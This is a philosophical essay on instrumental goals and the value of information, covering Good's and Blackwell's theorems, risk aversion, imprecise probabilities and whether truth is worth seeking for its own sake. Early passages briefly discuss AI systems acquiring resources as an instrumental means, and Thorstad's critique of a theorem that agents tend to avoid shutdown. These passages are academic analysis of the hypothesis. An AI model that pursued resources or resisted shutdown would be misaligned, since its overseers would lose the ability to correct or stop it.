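*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) explains such means through Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. In *Physics* II.9, Aristotle describes things that are necessary only if a certain end is to be achieved. A house, for example, requires bricks and beams in a suitable arrangement. Wood has no natural tendency to help people sleep, but a bed made from it has to be stable, roughly level and a reasonable height to serve that purpose.

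Fourie treats AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from the people who design and use them. If designers train a system to plan far ahead and then put it where resources are scarce, gathering resources may become necessary for its task even though nobody asked for it. Fourie contrasts these structural means with accidental ones, which arise when separate causes happen to combine, as in Aristotle's case of a man who goes to the market for something else, happens to meet someone who owes him money, and collects it. Fourie concludes that people can't expect to eliminate instrumental goals and should manage them instead, for example by shortening the period over which a system plans.

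Hypothetical necessity explains why an end requires means, but not why different ends require the same ones. A house needs beams, for example, while a bed needs a level surface. Even a house doesn't need bricks, since people also build with timber.

We can name something that nearly every end requires only by describing it very generally, perhaps as "resources", and then we learn little about what an agent will actually pursue. Gallow makes a similar complaint about defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost. Power of that kind is always worth having, but so is anything else that comes without cost, such as free birthday candles. Fourie's account is more informative when he ties it to a particular environment and length of time, but then the means are necessary only for some agents in some places.

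### How many ends are there?

Whether a goal serves "almost any end" depends on how we count ends. In the table, apart from income, the law licence helps with only one of the five ends, winning office. If we replaced that end with becoming a councillor, a mayor, a member of parliament, a minister or a president, the licence would help with most ends, five out of nine, but it would be no more useful than before.

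Thorstad raises a similar problem for a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent can enter rooms that contain several possible states, or it can shut down for good, which is a single state. They prove, roughly, that if we rearrange the rewards among the states in every possible way, most arrangements favour the rooms, and they conclude that agents will tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it only does something harmless, like counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would go to Dreamland. If this seems absurd because the ways of counting sheep are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

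Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about how an agent will behave by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. A crime is the best option in 18 of the 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four acts, but that doesn't mean he was unlikely to turn out law-abiding.

The sensible remedy is to weight each end by how likely the agent is to have it. Dividing "winning office" into five ends then makes no difference, because the five share the original end's probability. If Kate thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she will want to go into politics, the licence's usefulness in politics gets a weight of 10 per cent, however many offices there are. For a girl from a family of politicians, the figure might be 60 per cent. The hermit's column would get very little weight for either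 of them, but a great deal for the young Anthony.

With these weights, a goal is generalisable for a particular agent or kind of agent. This claim is much narrower than Bostrom's, but it is enough to justify Kate's savings. To set the weights, she still needs to find out what politicians and composers do each day and whether she would like doing it.

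## When does knowing more help, whatever one wants?

Kate, the teenager who doesn't know which career she will want, can't yet tell which facts she will need, but she may still suspect that knowing more would help her. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that supports this suspicion. Suppose someone chooses by expected utility and can look at some evidence first without giving anything up. Whatever she wants, looking never lowers the expected value of her choice, and it often raises it.

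Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised about betting on a horse called Eclipse. Torsell (2024) explains the puzzle in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given many further facts as well. On the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, both figures are correct, since each describes only how strongly certain evidence supports the conclusion that Eclipse will win. The puzzle is why anyone should prefer to bet on the figure that uses more evidence. Good answered that a person who uses more evidence can expect to choose better. Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, as had the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

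### One forecast and three people

Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to be dry or wet. A walker can go to the hills, which is worth 10 to her if it is dry and 0 if it is wet, or stay at home with a book, which is worth 6 either way. Without a forecast, going to the hills is worth 5 on average, so she stays at home and gets 6.

Now she finds a free forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time in either kind of weather. After a dry forecast, the hills are worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so she goes. After a wet forecast they are worth only 2, so she stays at home. The two forecasts are equally likely, so looking is worth

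0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7

The forecast adds 1 to what she can expect. A forecast that was always right would add 2, because she would get 10 on dry days and 6 on wet ones.

A kayaker whose river is too shallow without rain wants the opposite weather. A trip is worth 0 to him if it is dry and 10 if it is wet, and the same forecast helps him as much as it helps the first person. A third person is considering a museum visit that is worth 5 in any weather, so the forecast doesn't help with that decision.

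| | No forecast | Forecast right 80% of the time | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Walker** | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| **Kayaker** | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| **Museum visitor** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The forecast won't make every day better for the walker. On one day in ten, the forecast is dry but the hills are wet, and she gets 0 instead of 6. On four days in ten, she gets 10 instead of 6. Her average gain is 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.

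Even true evidence can mislead. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to her, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. She would stay in, but then she learns, correctly, that it isn't raining. Going out now looks worth 10, so she goes out, but it is windy and she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have got by staying in. Good's theorem is about what she can expect before she looks, so it allows for bad luck of this kind.

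Evidence is also worth nothing to the walker unless it might change what she does. If the forecast were right only 55 per cent of the time, going to the hills would be worth 5.5 after a dry forecast, and she would stay at home whatever the forecast.

### The proof

Write EU(a) for the expected utility of an act *a* on present evidence, and EU(a | e) for its expected utility after the agent learns *e*. The theorem is that

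Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max EU(a)

where each "max" picks out the best available act. The left side is the value of looking and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now.

1. Let a* be the act she would choose now.
2. Whatever she learns, a* is still available. The act she then chooses must therefore be worth at least EU(a* | e).
3. So the left side is at least Σ P(e) × EU(a* | e).
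4. That sum is just EU(a*), because averaging over everything she might learn brings her back to her present estimate. And EU(a*) is the right side.

Looking is strictly better if there is some chance that a* will no longer be among the best acts once she has looked.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to setting taxes. A government that wants to maximise the country's total after-tax income could choose one scheme for all fifty states or the best scheme for each state. The second policy must do at least as well, since the government can still pick the same scheme everywhere.

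Ramsey drew the idea as a graph, which Skyrms reproduces in *The Value of Knowledge*. For the walker, the horizontal axis is the probability of a dry day and the vertical axis is the value of her best choice. The line is flat at 6 until the probability reaches 0.6, then climbs to 10. A forecast moves her from 0.5 to either 0.2 or 0.8, where her best choices are worth 6 and 8. Their average is 7, which is more than the 6 her best choice is worth at 0.5. A graph is convex if a straight line joining any two of its points never passes below it. The graph of the value of an agent's best choice is always convex if she maximises expected utility.

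### What the proof assumes

The proof needs several conditions, some of them easy to overlook.

- The evidence is free, and getting it changes neither the acts available nor the state of the world.
- The agent will learn exactly one of a set of true-or-false answers that exclude each other and cover every possibility.
- She will update her probabilities correctly and then choose the best act, and she is sure of this in advance.
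- She has a definite probability for each state and ranks acts by expected utility.

Skyrms illustrates some of these conditions with cases where they fail. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry. He says he is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check. Ulysses expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe, so he has good reason not to listen, even though he would not have to give anything up to hear it.

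The theorem also requires that the agent's choice is not evidence about the state of the world, or at least that she doesn't treat it as evidence when she ranks her options. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that you would take just that box. You may take the closed box alone, or both it and an open box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news is that you are doing them, and it recommends taking only the closed box. Skyrms adds an offer to look inside the closed box before choosing, and assumes that the predictor is just as reliable about people who look. An evidential decision theorist will refuse, because she knows that after looking she would take both boxes whatever she saw, which would be evidence that the closed box was empty. Good's theorem still holds under causal decision theory,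 which counts only what an act causes.

### Not knowing which decision one will face

Unlike the walker, Kate doesn't know what she will want or what she will have to choose between. Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds for her. If Kate thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of becoming a walker, 30 per cent a kayaker and 20 per cent a museum visitor, the forecast is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 to her. (This assumes that she will know what she wants when she has to choose, and that her tastes aren't evidence about the weather.) None of the gains can be negative, so their weighted average can't be either.

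Pettigrew adds the condition that a person must also learn from the fact that she faces a particular decision. Suppose a woman reads about football and raises her estimate of the home side's chance of winning from a third to a half. A bookmaker then offers her a bet that pays 3 if they win and costs her 2 if they don't. He makes this offer only when he knows that they will lose. If she ignores the evidence his offer gives her, she will take a bet she would have refused if she had read nothing.

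If a person faces an additional, separate decision, any piece of information is worth at least as much to her as before, because it either helps with the new decision or makes no difference to it. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that one decision problem makes all information at least as valuable as another does only if it is, in effect, the other problem with a further decision added.

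### Blackwell's theorem

Good compared looking with not looking. In papers of 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for everyone. He defined a source by the probability of each signal in each state of the world. One source is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce its signals by altering the other's at random, without checking the state of the world.

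For example, if we take the forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time and reverse it on one day in four, chosen at random, the result is right 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65 per cent of the time. A forecast that is right 65 per cent of the time is therefore a garbling of the better one.

Blackwell proved that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. "Every decision problem" covers all the probabilities the agent might start with and all the payoffs she might assign. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a third equivalent condition, which is that an agent can carry out any strategy with the first source that she could carry out with the second.

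A garbling can't be better than the original, because someone with the 80 per cent forecast could always reverse it on one day in four and then act as she would have acted on the 65 per cent forecast. The converse is harder to prove: if the second source is *not* a garbling of the first, then somebody would do better with it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this by treating each strategy as a point in space. The strategies that the first source allows form a solid shape with no dents or holes. If the second source allows a strategy outside that shape, a flat surface can separate that strategy from the shape, and the direction the surface faces gives the payoffs of a decision for which the second source is better.

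Blackwell's theorem gives a precise sense in which information serves any end. Decision theory represents an agent's ends as payoffs, and the theorem holds for all payoffs. It therefore does not depend on how one counts or weighs ends, as the claim that a law licence serves "most ends" does. The walker, the kayaker and someone with far stranger wishes would each do at least as well with the ungarbled forecast as with the garbled one. The theorem does not guarantee that everyone gains, and the museum visitor would do no better with the ungarbled forecast.

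### Sources that cannot be ranked

Most pairs of sources are not related in this way. For example, a cautious forecaster might predict rain before every wet day and half of the dry ones, so only her forecasts of dry weather are completely reliable. A cheerful forecaster might predict dry weather before every dry day and half of the wet ones, so only his forecasts of rain are completely reliable.

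| | Cautious forecaster | Cheerful forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Walker** | 7 | 6.5 |
| **Kayaker** | 6.5 | 7 |

The walker does better with the cautious forecaster, whose dry forecasts are always right, than with the cheerful one, whose dry forecasts are right only two times in three. The kayaker does better with the cheerful forecaster. Since each forecaster is better for somebody, neither can be a garbling of the other, and nobody can say which is more informative without knowing what the listener wants.

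This is a serious limit on truth-seeking as a guide for someone whose ends are unsettled. Kate has reason to prefer a good book about fevers to a bad one, whatever she ends up doing, but Blackwell's theorem doesn't settle whether she should read about fevers or bassoons. Tarsney's way of comparing situations also leaves many pairs unranked.

*What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) measures the value of information when the payoffs are unknown by the largest gain it could bring under any set of non-negative payoffs. If that gain is small, the information can't matter much whatever the agent turns out to want, so Kate could use small figures to decide what not to study. When the gain is large, the payoffs that produce it show which ends the information would serve best.

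### When looking costs something

Nearly all inquiry takes effort. If a forecast adds 1 but takes 1.5 worth of effort to get, the walker should do without it. Pettigrew accounts for this by subtracting the effort from the payoffs, and he points out that inquiry also takes time someone could use for other things, such as making lunch instead of studying the sky.

The walker can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop gathering information, which the theorem doesn't settle. Suppose she has seen the free forecast and can also phone a friend in the hills who is never wrong, but making the call takes 1 off the value of her day. Before subtracting that 1, the call would raise the value of her day from 8 to 9.2 after a dry forecast, so it is worth making. After a wet forecast, it would raise the value only from 6 to 6.8, so it isn't.

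An agent's ends affect what it loses by learning as well as what it gains. Gallow's agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so every moment of study delays the delivery, even if the book is free. Even if delay did no harm, it would be a mistake always to wait for more evidence. Skyrms observes that someone who could always postpone a decision and always learn something more would never act.

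### Risk-averse agents

Many people would take £1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. The economist Maurice Allais devised this pair of choices. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money lets someone with both preferences maximise expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks such preferences can be rational. In her theory, an agent may give the chance of doing better than the worst outcome less weight than its probability.

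Suppose that the walker is risk-averse in this way and squares these probabilities. To value a gamble, she starts from its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of her chance of getting at least that much. After a dry forecast, the hills are worth 0.8² × 10 = 6.4 to her, so she will go. But before she looks at the forecast, she can see what this leads to: a 0.1 chance of 0, a 0.5 chance of 6 and a 0.4 chance of 10. She values that at

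0 + 0.9² × 6 + 0.4² × 4 = 5.5

If she doesn't look at the forecast, she stays at home and gets 6. She would therefore give up as much as 0.5 to avoid seeing it, even though it is free and fairly reliable. She would still want a perfect forecast, which is worth 6 + 0.5² × 4 = 7 to her.

The risk-averse walker would lose nothing by looking at the forecast if she could then stay at home regardless, but she knows that a dry forecast would tempt her out. Ahmed and Salow replace Good's principle with a weaker one, Conditionality, according to which a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to any question whenever she can do so freely. They count doing the same thing whatever the answer as one way of doing this. The walker can accept this principle. Her problem is that looking at the forecast takes away the plan she likes best.

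Paying to stay ignorant looks foolish, and it lets anyone who controls the forecast make money from her. Her defenders reply that she isn't wasting her money, because she would never actually look and then stay at home. Her critics can't appeal to Good's theorem either, because it assumes that expected utility is the right way to choose. Ahmed and Salow point out that a little learning can move someone further from the truth, and a person who dislikes risk may give that danger more weight.

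Buchak concludes in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* that our practical goals and the goal of having accurate beliefs can conflict even when we have plenty of time and resources. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* that if Buchak is right about risk, avoiding evidence can be commendable even from the point of view of accuracy.

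### Imprecise probabilities

Sometimes the evidence is too thin to support a definite probability. Suppose somebody has tossed two fair coins, one in view and one hidden, and may have arranged for them to match or to differ. A woman has no idea which, so her probability for a match is the whole range from 0 to 1 rather than 0.5. She follows a cautious rule, Γ-maximin, which ranks each act by its lowest expected value across that range.

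She can bet on the hidden coin, winning 3 if it is heads and losing 1 if it is tails. The coin is fair, so the bet is worth 1 to her. If she looks at the visible coin first and sees heads, the chance that the hidden coin is heads could be anything from 0 to 1, because she doesn't know whether the coins match. In the worst case the bet now loses 1, so she refuses it. She would also refuse it after seeing tails, so she knows beforehand that looking, though free, will make her give up a bet worth 1.

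Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that under this rule information never has negative value if the agent can choose any plan in advance, including one that ignores what she learns. His example shows what can happen when she can't ignore it. The agent can bet 1 that two such coins match, but she has to bet after one result and decline after the other. Her best plan then has a guaranteed value of −½, while never betting would be worth 0.

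Much therefore depends on how an agent handles a series of choices. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016), Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele find it hard to accept that a rational person would pay to avoid free evidence, but they also think a rational person can have imprecise beliefs. They prefer theories that merely permit her to avoid free evidence over theories that require her to.

Imprecise probabilities can also make it hard to say how much an inquiry is worth. In a decision Iskandar analyses about treating the side effects of chemotherapy, resolving all the uncertainty is worth between about £84 and £514 per patient, depending on which of the plausible probabilities one uses.

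### Misread and selected evidence

Pettigrew has a handkerchief in his pocket that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If you ask about its colour, he will truthfully say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. You can then take a gamble that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't. Before you ask, the gamble has an expected value of −⅓, so you would refuse it. Either answer leaves you with two colours, one of them teal. If you divide your confidence equally between them, the gamble seems to be worth ½, so you take it. Since you would take it whichever answer he gave, you lose ⅓ on average by asking, even though his answer is true.

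The mistake is to consider only what he told you and ignore how he chose it. If you know his policy, you can infer ochre from "teal or ochre" and refuse the gamble. You will take it only after the other answer, so asking is now worth ⅓. People who choose which truths to pass on, such as salesmen and campaign managers, can harm listeners who ignore how those truths were chosen.

In a case from Ahmed and Salow, the mistake is harder to correct. A clock has a single hand, no markings and sixty possible positions, and you can judge the hand's position only to within one place. If it points to 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so a 60-cent bet that pays $1 on an even number looks attractive, but you lose. If the hand is at an even number, the same reasoning leads you to bet on odd, and you lose again. You would do better not to look. Ahmed and Salow argue that, even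 if you knew the set-up, you couldn't work out the position from what you had learned, because you can't tell exactly what you have learned any more than you can tell exactly where the hand is. This view of perception is disputed. They also admit that looking would help if it left you fairly confident of the middle position. The case requires you to give each neighbouring position a probability above a quarter.

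Following a poor rule can have a similar effect. Suppose the walker goes to the hills whenever the probability of a dry day is above 0.5, although she should go only when it is above 0.6. With a forecast that is right 55 per cent of the time, she gets 5.5 on average after a dry forecast and 6 after a wet one. Her overall average is 5.75, less than the 6 she would get without the forecast. A forecast that was right 80 per cent of the time would still help her. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) gives the exact condition for rules that depend only on the agent's updated probabilities. In terms of payoffs, more informative evidence never lowers the expected payoff if and only if the expected payoff under the rule is a convex function of those probabilities. The walker's rule fails this condition because her expected payoff drops from 6 to 5 as the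 probability of a dry day passes 0.5.

A similar problem arises for people who update their beliefs incorrectly. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) shows that Blackwell's ranking generally stops matching usefulness once an agent departs from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. But *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2025) shows that a person with a wrong picture of how her evidence arises can do better by breaking that rule. So truth-seeking has to include both collecting evidence and learning how to weigh it.

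### When other people respond

In the cases so far, nobody else reacts to what the agent knows. Good's theorem doesn't cover cases where others do react, because gathering information can then change the situation she is choosing in.

The simplest cases involve telling other people. The brother who knows that his sister needs penicillin would not want to explain this to someone who wanted her dead. *Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) gives an example with two equally likely states, where telling another person the truth makes the informant worse off on average because they want different things. Telling a friendly audience can also be a problem. *Epistemic Horizon Minority Games* (2026) studies options that become less rewarding as more people choose them. For example, if a newspaper praises a quiet beach, the crowds it attracts make going there less rewarding, though people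 as a whole may still be better off.

Someone may also need to convince a person who weighs evidence differently. Iqbal and Rainforth describe a manufacturer who tests a batch of goods for a customer. She suspects four of the batch's sixteen zones and will accept it only if she is at least 80 per cent sure that it is good. If the manufacturer tests just enough to satisfy himself, he persuades her less than 1 per cent of the time. He does much better if he tests the zones she suspects and continues until she has made up her mind.

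In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that public information can harm everyone who receives it. Suppose two farmers know that a flood will destroy one of their crops, but not whose. Each crop is worth 100, so they agree to share whatever survives, and each is sure of 50. If each farmer's utility is the square root of what he gets, the agreement gives him a utility of about 7.1, while an even chance of 100 or nothing gives him an expected utility of 5. If a free forecast reveals, before they sign, whose crop will be lost, the lucky farmer will refuse to share. Ahead of the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 or nothing, and both would pay to prevent it.

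Private information can also backfire if others know that one has it. A woman is selling a used car that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth 8 to her and 10 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth nothing to either. If neither knows which it is, the car is worth 4 to her and 5 to him on average, so they can agree on 4.5. But if a mechanic inspects the car for her for free, and the buyer knows about the inspection but not its result, she can no longer sell it for 4.5. She wouldn't sell a good car for less than 8, so he concludes that any car she offers for less is bad. He won't pay 8 or more either, because the car may still be bad. She is left with either a good car or a worthless one, which is worth 4 to her on average, 0.5 less than she would have got without the inspection. If the buyer didn't know about the inspection, it would help her, because she could keep a good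 car and sell a bad one for 4.5, which would be worth 6.25 to her on average.

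## Is truth worth seeking only as a means?

Good's theorem is about information that might improve someone's choices. But many people would like to know why the dinosaurs died out, though few will ever make a decision that depends on the answer. Philosophers disagree about whether truth is worth seeking only because true beliefs help people get other things, or is also worth having for its own sake.

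### Kornblith and the toasters

Telling someone that her belief is unjustified seems to give her a reason to drop it, but where does that reason come from? The philosopher W. V. Quine described the theory of justified belief as a branch of engineering, the "technology of truth-seeking". We can use engineering to build a bridge if we want one, and a theory of justified belief to reach the truth if we want that. Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic Normativity*, asks why everyone should want the truth.

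Kornblith doesn't think the meanings of words can supply the answer. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stephen Stich imagined another culture that praises beliefs by standards quite different from ours. Our word "justified" may be a word of praise that means, roughly, "formed in a way that tends to produce true beliefs", but knowing what each culture's words mean wouldn't help anyone decide which standards to follow. Kornblith also doubts that he can appeal to a desire for truth shared by everyone, since people vary too much for any particular desire to be universal.

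Stich proposed that we judge ways of forming beliefs by their expected value, counting only what the person values for its own sake, such as health, happiness and the welfare of her children. By this standard, false beliefs sometimes do better than true ones. Wrenn's *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable* mentions one of Stich's cases, in which a traveller would be better off not knowing when his flight leaves, because the plane is going to crash in the mountains.

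Kornblith's reply starts from Stich's own method:

1. Anyone who wants anything has to choose between courses of action.
2. To choose well, she has to work out what each would lead to, how much she values those results and which course comes out ahead.
3. These calculations serve her ends only if she does them accurately.
4. So she has reason to want a way of forming beliefs that reliably produces true ones, whether or not she cares about truth for itself.

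Since everyone wants something, everyone has this reason. Kornblith illustrates it with a choice between two toasters. Suppose a woman cares only about happiness and forms her beliefs in whatever way makes her happiest. If she asks herself which toaster would make her happier, she will settle on the answer she would be happiest to believe, and may go home with a toaster that burns her breakfast. Kornblith thinks accuracy is what she needs most, but not all she needs, because a perfectly accurate method would be of little use if it took too long.

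In *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, McGrath points out that this reply assumes Stich's method would lead mostly to false beliefs. A woman who wanted to be happy would do best with true beliefs about oncoming cars, steep drops and toasters. She might do better with false ones about herself, politics or religion, where agreeing with influential people can matter more than being right. Kornblith has shown that she has a reason to want true beliefs, but not that she has more reason to want true beliefs on every subject than to want this mixture of true and false ones. McGrath suggests that Kornblith could answer that people can't form beliefs so selectively, which is a claim for psychologists to test.

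Some flattering beliefs are surely worth having, but it may be hard to choose them deliberately without seeing through them. Suppose a woman enjoys believing that she is an excellent driver, and the pleasure is worth 1 unit a week to her. One week in 200, the belief leads her to drive on an icy road when she should have stayed at home, which does her 300 units of harm on average. The belief then does 1.5 units of harm a week, more than the pleasure is worth. If she faced icy roads only one week in 400, the harm would be 0.75 units a week and the belief would be worth keeping. But to work out how dangerous the ice is for her, she needs an accurate idea of how well she drives, and once she has that, she can hardly go on thinking that she is excellent.

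Stich also had a more radical challenge, which Kornblith mentions only in a note. To call a belief true, we need some way of matching what is in a person's head with conditions in the world. Stich thought that many such ways were possible and that ours was just the one we happened to inherit, so he saw no special reason to prefer true beliefs to beliefs that some other scheme would count as successful. The woman in the shop can reply that she needs beliefs that let her predict which toaster will burn the bread. If another scheme picked out beliefs that did this equally well, she would have no reason to object to it, but she would still have to avoid wishful thinking.

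### Russell's left hand

Yudkowsky's *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* distinguishes epistemic rationality (systematically making one's beliefs more accurate) from instrumental rationality (systematically achieving what one values). If Kornblith is right, everyone has instrumental reasons to be epistemically rational. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2003 that epistemic rationality nevertheless isn't a kind of instrumental rationality.

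Grimm's *Epistemic Normativity* quotes Kelly's main example. Kelly has no interest in whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed. He doesn't care whether his belief about it is true or false, or whether he has one at all. But if he comes across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, such as several photographs of Russell writing, he has a strong reason to believe it, and it would be irrational of him to conclude that Russell was right-handed. Since the belief serves none of his goals, his reason for it doesn't seem to come from them.

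Kelly also considered people who would prefer not to know something. A woman on her way to see a film overhears a stranger give away the ending. Believing him will spoil her evening, so her goals count against it, but she has good reason to think that what he said is true.

An instrumentalist could reply that nobody knows in advance which evidence will matter, so following the evidence is a good general habit, and that this habit covers the evidence about Russell's hand. McGrath argues that a reason based on a general habit is far too weak. He has good reason to be someone who always wears a seatbelt, and this gives him some reason to wear one even when he is only moving his car from the driveway to the quiet street outside. But if the belt were uncomfortable, that alone might outweigh this reason. By contrast, when he thinks his cat is outside and then sees it asleep on the bookshelf, he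 has a decisive reason to give up his belief. If asked for that reason, he will mention the cat rather than the general benefits of having accurate beliefs.

Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen and Mattias Skipper offer a more specific account, on which a reason to believe something comes from a reason to have a true belief about that question. Better evidence gives a person a stronger reason because it makes her more likely to get a true belief. McGrath worries that wanting the truth more would then strengthen the reason too. Suppose a reason's strength is the probability that the belief is true multiplied by how much the truth matters. If the truth about a patient's illness is worth 10 to him and his evidence makes one diagnosis 60 per cent likely, he would have a reason of strength 6 to believe it. If the truth about Russell's hand is worth 1 to someone and her evidence makes it 99 per cent likely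 that he was left-handed, her reason would have a strength of only 0.99, even though she has much better reason to be confident than the patient does. For Kelly, the truth about Russell's hand is worth 0, so the same evidence would give him no reason to believe that Russell was left-handed.

Grimm looks for the answer in other people's goals. Kelly's other example is whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child. Most of us don't care, but Humphrey's biographer does, and she might one day rely on what we tell her. Grimm compares true belief to clean water. Even if a valet followed him everywhere with more than enough water for the rest of his life, he still shouldn't tip a barrel of sludge into a lake, because someone else may need to drink from it. Grimm thinks we have a moral obligation not to form careless beliefs on any subject, because people depend on one another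 for information and nobody can predict what others will want to know.

This explains well why we blame people for careless beliefs about things that don't interest them, but it doesn't seem to explain all of Kelly's point. A castaway who sees that the tide has carried off a shell she didn't want has a reason to believe that it is gone, even if she will never again meet anyone who could rely on her for that information.

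So Kelly seems to be right that evidence gives people reasons for belief regardless of what they want. But his examples concern people who already have the evidence. They don't suggest that those people should have gone to an archive to find out which hand Russell wrote with. Whether to look for evidence is a question about how to spend one's time, and the answer does depend on what one wants.

### Curiosity and the motes of dust

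Aristotle's *Metaphysics* opens with the claim that "All men by nature desire to know". His evidence is the pleasure we take in our senses, especially sight, which we value even when we aren't going to do anything. Someone who climbs a hill to see the view would still want to see it even if seeing it led to nothing further. By that test, seeing what is there is one of her intrinsic goals.

*Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values* (Grimm, 2008) discusses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that our interest in information comes from practical concerns and from curiosity. We ask a doctor for a diagnosis because we want to get well, but the extinction of the dinosaurs simply fascinates us. Goldman accepts that curiosity may have evolved because it helped our ancestors survive. It doesn't follow that curious people are trying to survive, any more than people who enjoy sweet food are trying to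 store energy.

Grimm compares curiosity to thirst. To a thirsty person, drinking seems good in itself, apart from keeping her body working. But thirst is a desire for one kind of thing, whereas curiosity seems to have no limits. This has led some philosophers, including Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch, to think that every truth is worth having to some extent. They admit that most truths aren't worth the trouble of finding out, but think this is only because we have limited time and more important things to do.

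Grimm asks us to imagine a library desk with a face-down piece of paper and 53 motes of dust on it. Most people would turn the paper over, and nobody would count the dust. If we wanted truth as such, counting the dust would satisfy us just as well. We could get new truths with even less effort by joining pairs of things we already believe. Kvanvig and Lynch could say that the paper has additional attractions, such as the prospect of learning someone's secrets, and that we would eventually count the dust if we lived forever. Grimm answers that if he ever came to think dust was worth counting, immortality would be a dreary prospect.

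Grimm explains what has gone wrong with an example about reading. He wants to read *Don Quixote* for its own sake because it is funny and poignant, not because he values reading as such. He has no wish to read the small print in a Sears catalogue. In the same way, we may want to know some things for their own sake because of what they are about. Grimm thinks that intellectual curiosity typically begins in puzzlement, when we see that things might have been otherwise and wonder why they are this way, as when we ask why the tide is sometimes high and sometimes low. He distinguishes this from our curiosity about what the stranger in the café is reading, which he traces to practical concerns. There are endless puzzling questions, which may be why curiosity seems unlimited, but there are also endless dull questions that do not make us curious.

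This account of curiosity as a goal seems right. Someone can love music for its own sake without enjoying car alarms, and nobody would conclude that she wants music only as a means to something else.

Trivial truths are more awkward for Goldman's theory of justified belief. He judges a way of forming beliefs by how well it leads to truths on topics of interest. He leaves out other truths because he sees no value in knowing, for example, the 323rd entry in the Wichita telephone directory. Grimm imagines someone who idly glances over his desk and concludes that it has eighteen motes of dust on it. This is little more than a guess, so the belief is unjustified even if it happens to be right. But if truths about dust have no value, Goldman can't say the belief is unjustified because the man pursued something valuable in a bad way. If they do have value, we return to Kvanvig and Lynch's view that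 even trivial truths are valuable.

Ernest Sosa avoids this problem by treating truth as the aim of belief without asking whether the aim is worth anything, just as we can call an assassin's shot clumsy without approving of murder. Grimm objects that a man with no wish to kill has no reason to become a better shot, whereas a man who learns that his belief is unjustified has reason to reconsider it even if he doesn't care about the truth.

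### The least of all goods

Wrenn argues that truth probably isn't an intrinsic good, and that if it is one, it is the least of them. He accepts that the doomed flight doesn't show that truth lacks intrinsic value, because something can be good in itself and still matter less than staying alive. To find out how much truth is worth on its own, we have to consider "pointless" truths, which have nothing to recommend them except being true. His example is whether the number of blades of grass in his yard is prime.

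Kvanvig's best argument for valuing even pointless truths is that a being who knew everything would be closer to the ideal than one who knew everything except those truths. Wrenn grants that many people feel this way, but he points out that this shows only that we should accept pointless truths when doing so requires giving up nothing. That would be so if they had any value at all, however small, so the argument doesn't settle what we should be willing to give up for them.

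Wrenn holds that there is nothing we ought to give up for truth for its own sake, as there would be if truth were better than any other intrinsic good. Someone who wouldn't forgo one more bite of chocolate cake to save the *Mona Lisa* would be mistaken about the value of beauty, but someone who wouldn't put up with a ten-minute headache to learn a million pointless truths isn't mistaken about the value of truth. Wrenn doesn't object to accepting the headache, but thinks nobody has to.

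Wrenn then argues that the value is probably zero. If each pointless truth were worth even a billionth as much as avoiding the headache, two billion of them would be worth more than avoiding it. Since no number of them seems to be enough, the simplest explanation is that each is worth nothing. One could reply that each new truth adds less value than the one before. If each added half as much, an endless supply would be worth no more than twice the first. He rejects this reply in a note, arguing that something's intrinsic value shouldn't depend on what else a person has.

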